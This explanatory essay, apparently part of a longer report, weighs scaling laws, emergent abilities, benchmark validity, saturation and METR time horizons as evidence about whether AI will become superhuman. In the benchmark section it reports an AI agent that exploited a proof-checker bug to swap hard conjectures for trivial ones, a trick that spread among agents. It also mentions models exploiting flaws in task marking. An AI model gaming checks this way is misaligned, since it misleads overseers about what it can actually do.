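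The constants from Hoffmann's team also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 of the training runs from the coloured dots on a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original constants matched these data poorly because rounding had made them less accurate and the fitting software had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. The new fit puts E at 1.82, with exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for tokens. It predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the model ten times larger.

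The loss falls smoothly in both versions of the formula, but they differ in how much further it can fall. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above E in the original fit and 0.16 above it in the new one. The two values of E differ by 0.13, slightly more than the reduction in loss that the original formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

### Why E is not human level

The curve flattens towards a constant, E, which measures how unpredictable the text is. Although people wrote the text, E is not the level of human ability. To reach E, a model would have to predict everything that the preceding text makes predictable, including the prime factors and experimental results in Yudkowsky's examples. No person could do this, so a model that reached E would be far better than people at predicting text. The formula has no term for human performance, so E does not measure how good people are at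 chemistry or law.

E also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues warn that, for this reason, some constants in their laws have no fundamental meaning.

A model could also overtake people at an important task with almost no visible change in its loss, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult step in a mathematical argument, and a model learns to take such steps, raising the probability it gives to those tokens from 1% to 90%. Its loss on them falls by 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045. The standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues report for E alone is 0.03, more than sixty times as large. A visible fall in the loss, on the other hand, could come entirely from better guesses about spelling, names and style. So whether the loss curve is flattening or falling is weak evidence about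 whether abilities are levelling off or approaching anything superhuman.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The strongest early sign that loss and ability don't always improve together came from tests on which small models failed completely and large ones succeeded. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, mainly three-digit addition and subtraction, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

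One of the cases Wei and colleagues describe bears directly on whether AI needs new methods. In the Word in Context test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the design of the network or its training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the changes they had suggested. So a model's failure at a task doesn't show that scaling can't fix it. But this is only one test, and beating chance is much easier than outperforming people. Wei and colleagues also list dozens of tasks on which even the largest models of the time did no better than chance.

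Tasks that current models fail have been described as candidates for future emergence. This is weak evidence for the forecast that scaling will lead to superhuman AI. If nobody can say in advance which abilities will appear, or at what scale, almost any pattern of successes and failures would fit the forecast.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that sudden jumps in ability as models grow mostly come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model receives credit only if it gets all ten right. If it gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it succeeds with probability p¹⁰, so a steady rise in p can produce a sharp rise in the score.

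| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

If five models get each step of a ten-step problem right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and a problem counts as solved only when every step is right, the models would seem to make no progress at first and then jump ahead. A small test makes the jump look sharper. On a test of 100 such problems, the weakest model has about a 91% chance of solving none, and researchers would then record it as lacking the ability.

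Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the scores improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing marking but used many more problems, even the smallest models scored better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two marking methods, both all-or-nothing.

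Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and called it incomplete, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, where the score doesn't depend on getting a series of steps right. But multiple-choice marking also has a threshold, since a model gets the mark only if it gives the right option the highest probability. If that probability rises from 24% to 26% to 28% while the model's favourite wrong option stays at 27%, its mark goes from 0 to 0 to 1. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the probabilities as the score instead, the jumps they examined in Google's LaMDA models disappeared.

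The critique explains most of the famous examples, but probably not every jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. These are very basic features of language in small models, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning in large ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that a careful choice of metric removes some irregularities but not others.

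Only the suddenness of the improvement is a "mirage". For someone who needs all ten steps of a task done correctly, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time is far more useful than one that does so 70% of the time. Forecasters can see such a change coming if the success rate per step keeps rising smoothly, but they need to know that rate for the task in question, which the average loss on web text doesn't show.

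### Predicting test scores from loss

Researchers have tried to predict test scores from compute by fitting scaling laws. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual two-stage method. The first stage predicts the loss from compute, and the second converts the loss into a score with an S-shaped curve. The second stage is fragile because the fitted curve can depend on the starting values and settings of the fitting procedure.

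*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined, one by one, the 46 tests in an earlier study that had reported reliable laws. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 tests (39%). On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to extrapolate.

Small changes in the experiment could also alter the result. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another when the researchers measured the loss on ordinary web pages, but more slowly when they measured it on computer code. Results on a common-sense quiz showed an erratic trend in one study and a clean scaling law in another, but the studies used different numbers of answer choices, among other things.

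The 39% figure comes from one set of models and one choice of tests, so it isn't a general estimate of the share of abilities that scale predictably. Some trends were also missed. In one study, a reading test called BoolQ seemed to have no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one.

Other work is more encouraging. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points to controlled experiments in which accuracy often follows a simple power law in training compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a finding that loss tracks ability across model sizes and designs, as long as the training data stay the same. Differences in data could therefore explain reversals between models trained on different text. They don't explain all the irregular tests, because Lourie and colleagues found that most were irregular even with the data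 held fixed. In practice, developers also change their data between generations, and further training shifts scores without changing pretraining compute.

Prediction has improved since then. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones, without assuming that scores follow any particular formula. Across 66 tests, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves.

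These methods still work poorly when all the small models score zero, since there is no trend to extend. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), nobody had tested the earlier laws on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of zero scores by giving each model part of a worked solution, for instance the first 30%, and asking it to finish. With enough help, even weak models solve some problems. They repeat this with hints of different lengths, fit a single S-shaped surface relating scores to model size and amount of help, and use it to predict a larger model's score with no help.

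One trial used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a series of base models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. In this trial, the help came instead from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced each word. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, the method predicted the score of a model trained with 10²³, a thousand times more. The forecast was within three percentage points of the true score of 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, including a mathematics competition and a set of very hard expert questions, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

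This is good evidence that the link between scale and scores is more regular than the raw scores suggest. But the method needs either a correct solution to reveal or a stronger model to help. Neither is usually available for a problem beyond the best human experts, so forecasts work best for abilities that somebody already has. Whether a high score on such tests amounts to general ability is a separate question.

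### Breaks in the laws

A scaling law can also fit everything observed so far and fail later. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) models this with a curve made of several power laws, joined smoothly at points called breaks, where the slope changes. The curve can describe trends in scores that suddenly speed up, slow down or reverse. It gave the most accurate extrapolations on 75% of a set of 20 language tasks, while the best of four older formulas came first on 10%.

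Fitting a flexible curve doesn't help if the break lies beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues trained networks to add four-digit numbers and found that progress sped up sharply at around 415 training examples. They could predict later results accurately only if they included networks trained on at least 720 examples, already past the break. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) concludes more generally that such extrapolations are inherently uncertain.

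To see how much a break can matter, suppose a model's error is 1 at some starting amount of compute and falls with an exponent of 0.3. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the error is 0.126. After another thousandfold increase, it is 0.016 if the exponent stays the same, but 0.063 if the exponent drops to 0.1. The second error is four times as high, although the two curves are identical through the first thousandfold increase. Breaks can also make improvement faster, as the addition example shows. They therefore widen the range of possible outcomes in both directions, and the range grows the further the curve is extended. Nobody knows where on the curve superhuman general intelligence lies, so a forecaster who extends the curve to reach it has to extrapolate an unknown distance.

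### The supply of human text

The Hoffmann formula also assumes that developers can keep finding text. The 2026–2032 estimate that RAND cites comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, in the 2024 revision of their 2022 paper *Will we run out of data?* They estimate that search engines cover about 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they arrive at about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. This is far more than the 20 to 30 trillion in LeCun's comparison of text with vision.

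Villalobos and colleagues expect that developers would keep between 10% and 40% of the available text after removing duplicates and poor text. But a model can learn more by reading the same text again, which they estimate is equivalent to multiplying the supply by up to five. The two adjustments roughly cancel, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would use up the supply in a little over four years. The median forecast is that this will happen in 2028.

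The limited supply of text would raise the predicted loss only slightly. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a model that used the whole supply efficiently would need about 5 × 10²⁸ operations of compute, some 85,000 times as much as Chinchilla. That implies about 20 trillion parameters. The original Hoffmann formula predicts a loss of 1.74 for this model and 1.72 for an infinitely large model trained on the same text. The infinitely large model's loss is only 0.03 above E, and in the new fit that gap is only 0.01.

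The formula therefore predicts that by the time human text ran out, more of it would reduce loss only slightly. But this calculation extends the formula to 800 times more text than any model in the original fit had seen, and the last few hundredths of loss may depend on many rare and difficult abilities, as the example of the mathematical steps showed. Text would also run out much sooner in a subject with only a few hundred good papers than across the web as a whole.

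A shortage of human-written text would count mainly against the narrow claim. Villalobos and colleagues think developers may continue with machine-generated text, other data such as video, or methods that learn more from each token. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly by training models on the results of their own actions, in simulations and in the real world.

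### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

If models have to learn through reinforcement learning instead of from human text, the scaling laws for reinforcement learning matter more than those for loss. Caballero and colleagues fitted their broken curves to several cases, including AlphaZero learning Connect Four, two other programs learning simple video games, and a language model trained on human ratings. In each case, a curve fitted to results from smaller amounts of training predicted the results from larger amounts well.

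These fits show that progress in reinforcement learning can be regular, but most of them concern games, where the program can practise without limit and the score is exact. So they are a weak basis for predicting the progress of language models that now use much of their training compute for reinforcement learning. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that easier versions of tasks could make such training more predictable too, but didn't test this.

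Unlike a law for loss, a law of this kind flattens at a level that depends on the task and the method, not on how unpredictable human text is. In a board game, that level may be perfect play, far above any person. On a fixed set of programming problems, it can be at most 100% solved, which a good programmer may well be able to reach. In both cases, the law predicts only how performance on one task changes with more compute. The broad claim requires progress to extend from tasks with a clear reward to nearly all others, which no curve fitted to a single task can measure.

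### What another point on the curve would add

Suppose a developer trains a base model with ten times more compute than any before it, and its loss matches the formula's prediction. This result wouldn't surprise someone who expects scaling to produce superhuman general intelligence, or most people who doubt that it will. Someone who thinks progress will stop near human level can still expect the loss to keep approaching E, the formula's irreducible loss. The loss on web text could also fall just as smoothly if superhuman ability stays within fields where answers can be checked, or if it requires a new method.

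For example, if the result had a probability of 0.95 under the broad claim and 0.90 under its rivals, observing it would raise a 30% belief in the broad claim only to 31%, while a clear miss would lower it to 18%. Several successes in a row would add little further evidence, since they all test the same regularity.

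## What benchmark scores show

It is hard to tell from a model's loss on web text what the model can do, so most forecasters look at benchmark scores instead. When a model answers 90% of the questions on a mathematics exam correctly, people usually conclude that it can do mathematics and would do about as well on problems outside the exam. That conclusion is wrong if the model saw the answers during training, if its developer trained it specifically for that exam, or if it could find the answers without doing the mathematics. Calling the score superhuman also requires a strong human score for comparison, and questions hard enough that a superhuman model could outscore the best people.

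### How the inference can fail

Contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data, is hard to rule out for any test on the public web. Some test makers therefore keep their problems secret, as the research organisation Epoch AI does with FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. The hardest form "Tier 4". OpenAI paid for the test and can see part of it, so comparing its models' scores on the problems it has and the ones it lacks could show whether access makes a difference. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically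 significant.

These results make it unlikely that the model had memorised the Tier 4 answers, but they don't rule out a smaller effect from contamination. With 28 problems in one group and 20 in the other, the standard error of the difference is about 14 percentage points, so a ten-point boost could easily go unnoticed.

A developer can also raise a score by training a model on thousands of questions similar to the test's, without using the test's own. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found signs of such specialisation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where they gave each of 179 models a single ability number and used it to predict the model's scores. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several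 Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies trained for different things. Training on coding problems may make a model really better at coding, but its coding score is then a poor guide to how well it does tasks its developer neglected.

Models also find shortcuts. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. The checker did not detect the cheating, but several other agents pointed it out, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. FrontierMath allows a more ordinary shortcut because it marks only the final answer, often a number or formula, and lets the model run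 code. A model could work out a few small cases, guess the pattern and get full marks without being able to prove its answer.

The comparison with humans can be weak too. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, skilled people from outside the field score about 22%, which is less than guessing would get. Experts in the field score about 81%, and by the summer of 2026 the best model had reached about 95%. On WMDP Chemistry, a test of knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, people with a doctorate in the subject score 43% and the best model scores 81%. The test rewards recall across the whole of chemistry, and a chemist knows only part of the field well. The model's lead therefore shows that it remembers more chemistry than a chemist does, but it doesn't show that the model would do better research.

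### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as openness to experience, so they ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability or trait it is meant to measure. The two standard checks are that scores on tests of the same ability rise and fall together (convergent validity) and that they are more closely related to each other than to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If models' scores on one mathematics test are as closely related to their scores on geography trivia as to their scores on another mathematics test, the scores are evidence of a general ability to do well on tests, but not of a separate mathematical ability.

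*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis by Ryan Kearns released in February 2026, applied this approach to 4,395 openly available models. It used their scores on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks such as logic puzzles, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The average rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 means two tasks rank the models in the same order. The correlation was 0.93 between two tasks that both involve recalling details from a list, but only 0.11 between a sports quiz and a puzzle about who is lying.

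Kearns then used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden abilities that could explain all the scores. The standard version found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation shared across tasks. Earlier researchers had found a similar factor and named it "artificial general ability". Kearns argues that it mostly reflects model size. In his own version, size can influence each ability, and scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve. This version produced three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. One involves simple counting and parsing and improves even in fairly small models. Another involves reasoning steps and common sense. The third involves following a situation through many steps and is mostly present in the largest models.

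The results only partly support the argument about size. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve but left out size, the dominant factor split in nearly the same way (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have caused the split. After he removed the effect of size on each task, the average correlation was still 0.48. His version predicted scores on a task left out of the fit with a lower average error than an earlier method (1.16 against 1.47), but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

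Whatever the cause, the scores vary together so much that gains on twenty benchmarks are far fewer than twenty independent pieces of evidence. The data also come only from multiple-choice puzzles, so they can't show whether the same factors matter for open-ended work.

A test can also fail to predict performance elsewhere. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to measure intelligence, with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. The two often ranked models differently. Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality directly, as average success across a wide range of tasks, instead of looking for a hidden "intelligence". They would also track how success falls as tasks get harder, because a model that solves every easy task and no hard ones can have the same average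 as one that solves half the tasks at every level.

This is closer to what "better at nearly all cognitive tasks" means, but the average depends on which tasks are included. Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of tasks that software can mark and 30% of tasks that software can't. The model averages 82% if software can mark 80% of the tasks in the sample, but 62.5% if software can mark only half. Benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to mark, so an average over existing benchmarks would hide the weakness that many sceptics expect.

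### Joining many tests into one scale

No single test covers the whole range of models. GPT-2 and the first GPT-4 would both score about zero on the hardest mathematics problems, and recent models would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Ho and colleagues therefore put 38 benchmarks on one scale, using a formula adapted from educational testing, where it is known as item response theory:

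expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The test's slope determines how quickly the score changes with ability around that point. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores, without using information about release dates or compute.

Models that took more than one test make it possible to compare the tests. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and model A scores 50% on the old test and 12% on the new one, so the new test is two units harder. Model B never took the old test but scores 88% on the new one, so B is two units above the new test's difficulty and four units above A. The formula predicts that B would score 98% on the old test. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and test.

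Epoch AI uses the same formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new scores appear. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4 points, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. The last two rows of the table extend the example to higher abilities.

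| Model's ability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 170 | 88% | 99.4% |
| 180 | 94% | 99.9% |

Going from 140 to 150 raises the expected ARC-AGI score by 47 percentage points, while going from 170 to 180 raises it by half a percentage point. A scale that combines several benchmarks can still measure the second improvement if a harder test is available.

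Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rise seemed to speed up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

A rising index is good evidence that models are improving at something many tests measure. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the single ability number explained about 71% of the variation on average. A rising index is weaker evidence about scaling, because better training methods raise it too. Ho and colleagues compared Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and estimated that ability would have risen by about 0.3 units a year even if compute had stayed the same. That is more than half of the total rise,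 though their estimates range from 0.1 to 0.5.

The index can't show whether models have passed people, because its units are arbitrary. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would not change its predictions. Neither would doubling them all and halving every slope. Someone has to choose the zero and the size of a unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to zero, while Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the values mean nothing by themselves and that the scale has no maximum.

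Researchers could mark human level on the scale by giving people the same tests, but its position would depend on the tests they chose. Most people do almost perfectly on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI and little better than guessing on graduate-level science, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so a single number can't represent both abilities. A straight upward trend is therefore about as likely under the broad claim as under the view that models will become superhuman only where answers can be checked. The trend would be evidence against progress stopping near human level only if researchers knew where on the scale that level was.

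### FrontierMath and saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so high that it no longer separates models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened to MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly get above 93% without cheating. A model that had learned the answer key's mistakes could even outscore one that knew every correct answer. On a chart, the scores look as if ability had levelled off. AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU results.

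The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath rose from about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Models may run code and use up to a million tokens on each problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. GPT-6 Astra set the September 2026 score by solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), AI systems had by then solved every problem at least once, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

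The last two scores in this series come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 the organisation found faults affecting two Tier 4 problems; one of the faults was in its own marking software. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. The revised version, released in June, corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If all 19 were impossible to get right as first written, the highest possible score on the old version was 62%. Some of the jump from 38% to 97.6% may therefore come from repairs to the test.

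Even so, the rise is very large. It is strong evidence against the view that language models would get stuck below the level of research mathematics. Like other successes in mathematics, though, it does little to show whether superhuman ability would extend beyond fields where answers can be checked. The test is also almost useless for measuring further progress, because even a far more capable model could gain at most 2.4 points.

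Tier 4 also cannot show that a model is better than the best mathematicians in their own specialities. The problems come from most of the major branches of mathematics, so probably no single person could score 97.6%. That would put GPT-6 Astra in the third of Cunningham's four grades, better overall than the best individual. It would not put the model in the fourth, because people had already answered every question on the test.

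### Testing above human level

When a test is marked against answers that people already know, the highest possible score is complete agreement with the answer key. A system slightly better than the people who wrote the key therefore gets the same score as one that is vastly better. Where the key is wrong, a system loses marks for answering correctly.

However, people don't have to know an answer in advance if they can reliably check it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Bloom picked them from a list of 652 for their interest and difficulty. To solve one, a system has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none.

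This test can measure performance well beyond what mathematicians have achieved. Because the list of problems is fixed, the results also include failures, which announcements of AI proofs usually leave out. However, a low score could reflect the small budget as much as a lack of ability, and some problems may be open mainly because few people have worked on them. The main limitation is that the method depends on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and fields such as history and management have no equivalent.

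Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty "the evaluation problem". AI systems under strong pressure to raise a score can quickly use up a fixed test or find its bugs, as the agents at the simulated conference did. Once systems exceed human level, people can no longer supply solutions for comparison or judge the results themselves, at least not fast enough. Nobody knows how to design a finite, practical test of general superhuman intelligence, as opposed to separate skills. Genewein and colleagues think the problem could become serious enough to slow AI progress.

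Genewein and colleagues propose automating the making of tests as one remedy. A program can set problems for a system much stronger than itself, for example by multiplying two large primes and having the system find the factors. Another option is to let AI systems compete. In chess ratings, a player who is expected to score 91% against an opponent is rated 400 points higher. If program A has that advantage over program B, and B has it over the best human, A is rated 800 points above the best human, even if A has never played a human. They also mention SuperARC, which generates puzzles at chosen levels of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given pattern. Such puzzles can keep getting harder without depending on what people know.

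These methods can measure ability far above human level, but only on tasks with a clear winner or a computable answer. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to build a practical test of general intelligence from them.

The other remedy is to set open-ended goals that a system could reach only with general ability, such as making scientific progress. Results on such goals are rare, slow and noisy. If an AI system designed a promising drug today, the clinical trials might take years, and developers would have replaced the system several times before the results came in.

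## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, and the units of an index that combines many benchmarks have no meaning on their own. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by the research non-profit METR, proposed a measure that avoids both problems. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. The horizons of the best models have grown exponentially since 2019. Because the unit is hours, readers can extend the trend to tasks that take a person a month or a year. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit METR's chart of this trend with convincing many people that AI as a whole is advancing exponentially.

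### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks that a program can score, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from a few seconds to 30 hours. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours.

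Each model then attempts every task several times without human help. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the marking, and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes people, and h and β are the values that best fit the results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item-response formula that Epoch AI uses for its index, except that a task's difficulty is the logarithm of a measured human time.

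Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8, the term in brackets is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. If β = 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% therefore has a horizon of 3 hours at 80% and about 7 minutes at 99%. Real curves can be flatter. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over one hour, which implies a β of about 0.6.

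A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of about that length, and a model's chances on individual tasks can differ widely. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. It always solved a third of the tasks of about that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knew the code well would often be faster.

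### From minutes to a working week

In the March 2025 results, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the expanded set (95% interval 107 to 161), compared with 165 days on the original set.

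| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

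After Opus 4.6, models began to exceed what METR's tasks could reliably measure. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR judged the model roughly on trend, partly based on information from Anthropic. It also thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

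*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version of METR's time horizon plot, released on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including tests of judgement on which models did poorly. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the newest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

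The choice of tasks and starting year partly explains why the estimated doubling time fell from 7 months to 131 days to 3.6 months. In January 2026, METR still found a doubling time of 196 days when it included models back to 2019, but 89 days when it counted only models since 2024. The 89-day figure is shorter than the November update's 3.6 months (about 110 days). So growth has been faster since about 2023 than before, but these numbers don't show that it sped up again in 2026.

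The trend has passed one test against later data. In March 2025, METR wrote that AI agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend continued for two to four more years. At seven months per doubling, a one-hour horizon would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. The reported figure is about 40 hours, although it comes from a different set of tasks. People who expected growth to level off soon after March 2025 were wrong, and the horizon grew faster than the trend predicted.

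The chart doesn't show what caused the growth, because it plots horizons against release dates and doesn't measure compute. Larger training runs, better algorithms and more reinforcement learning all contribute to the same line. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. That pattern fits the claim that scaling leads to broadly superhuman AI, but it fits at least as well with the view that models become superhuman only at tasks with checkable answers.

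### How accurate the horizons are

The longest tasks matter most for measuring the newest models, but their lengths are the least certain. For version 1.1 of its test, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The test also had few tasks that the best models failed. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites both problems to explain why the interval around the estimate for Opus 4.6 is so wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twice the length of the longest task in the test.

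A few tasks can change the result considerably. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that then mattered most for the best models. Most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, which developers deliberately train for. When METR left out the 15% of its tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all the difference came from a handful of machine-learning research problems. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and the model was unusually good at similar problems elsewhere, so its success on them may reflect a real strength in one kind of work.

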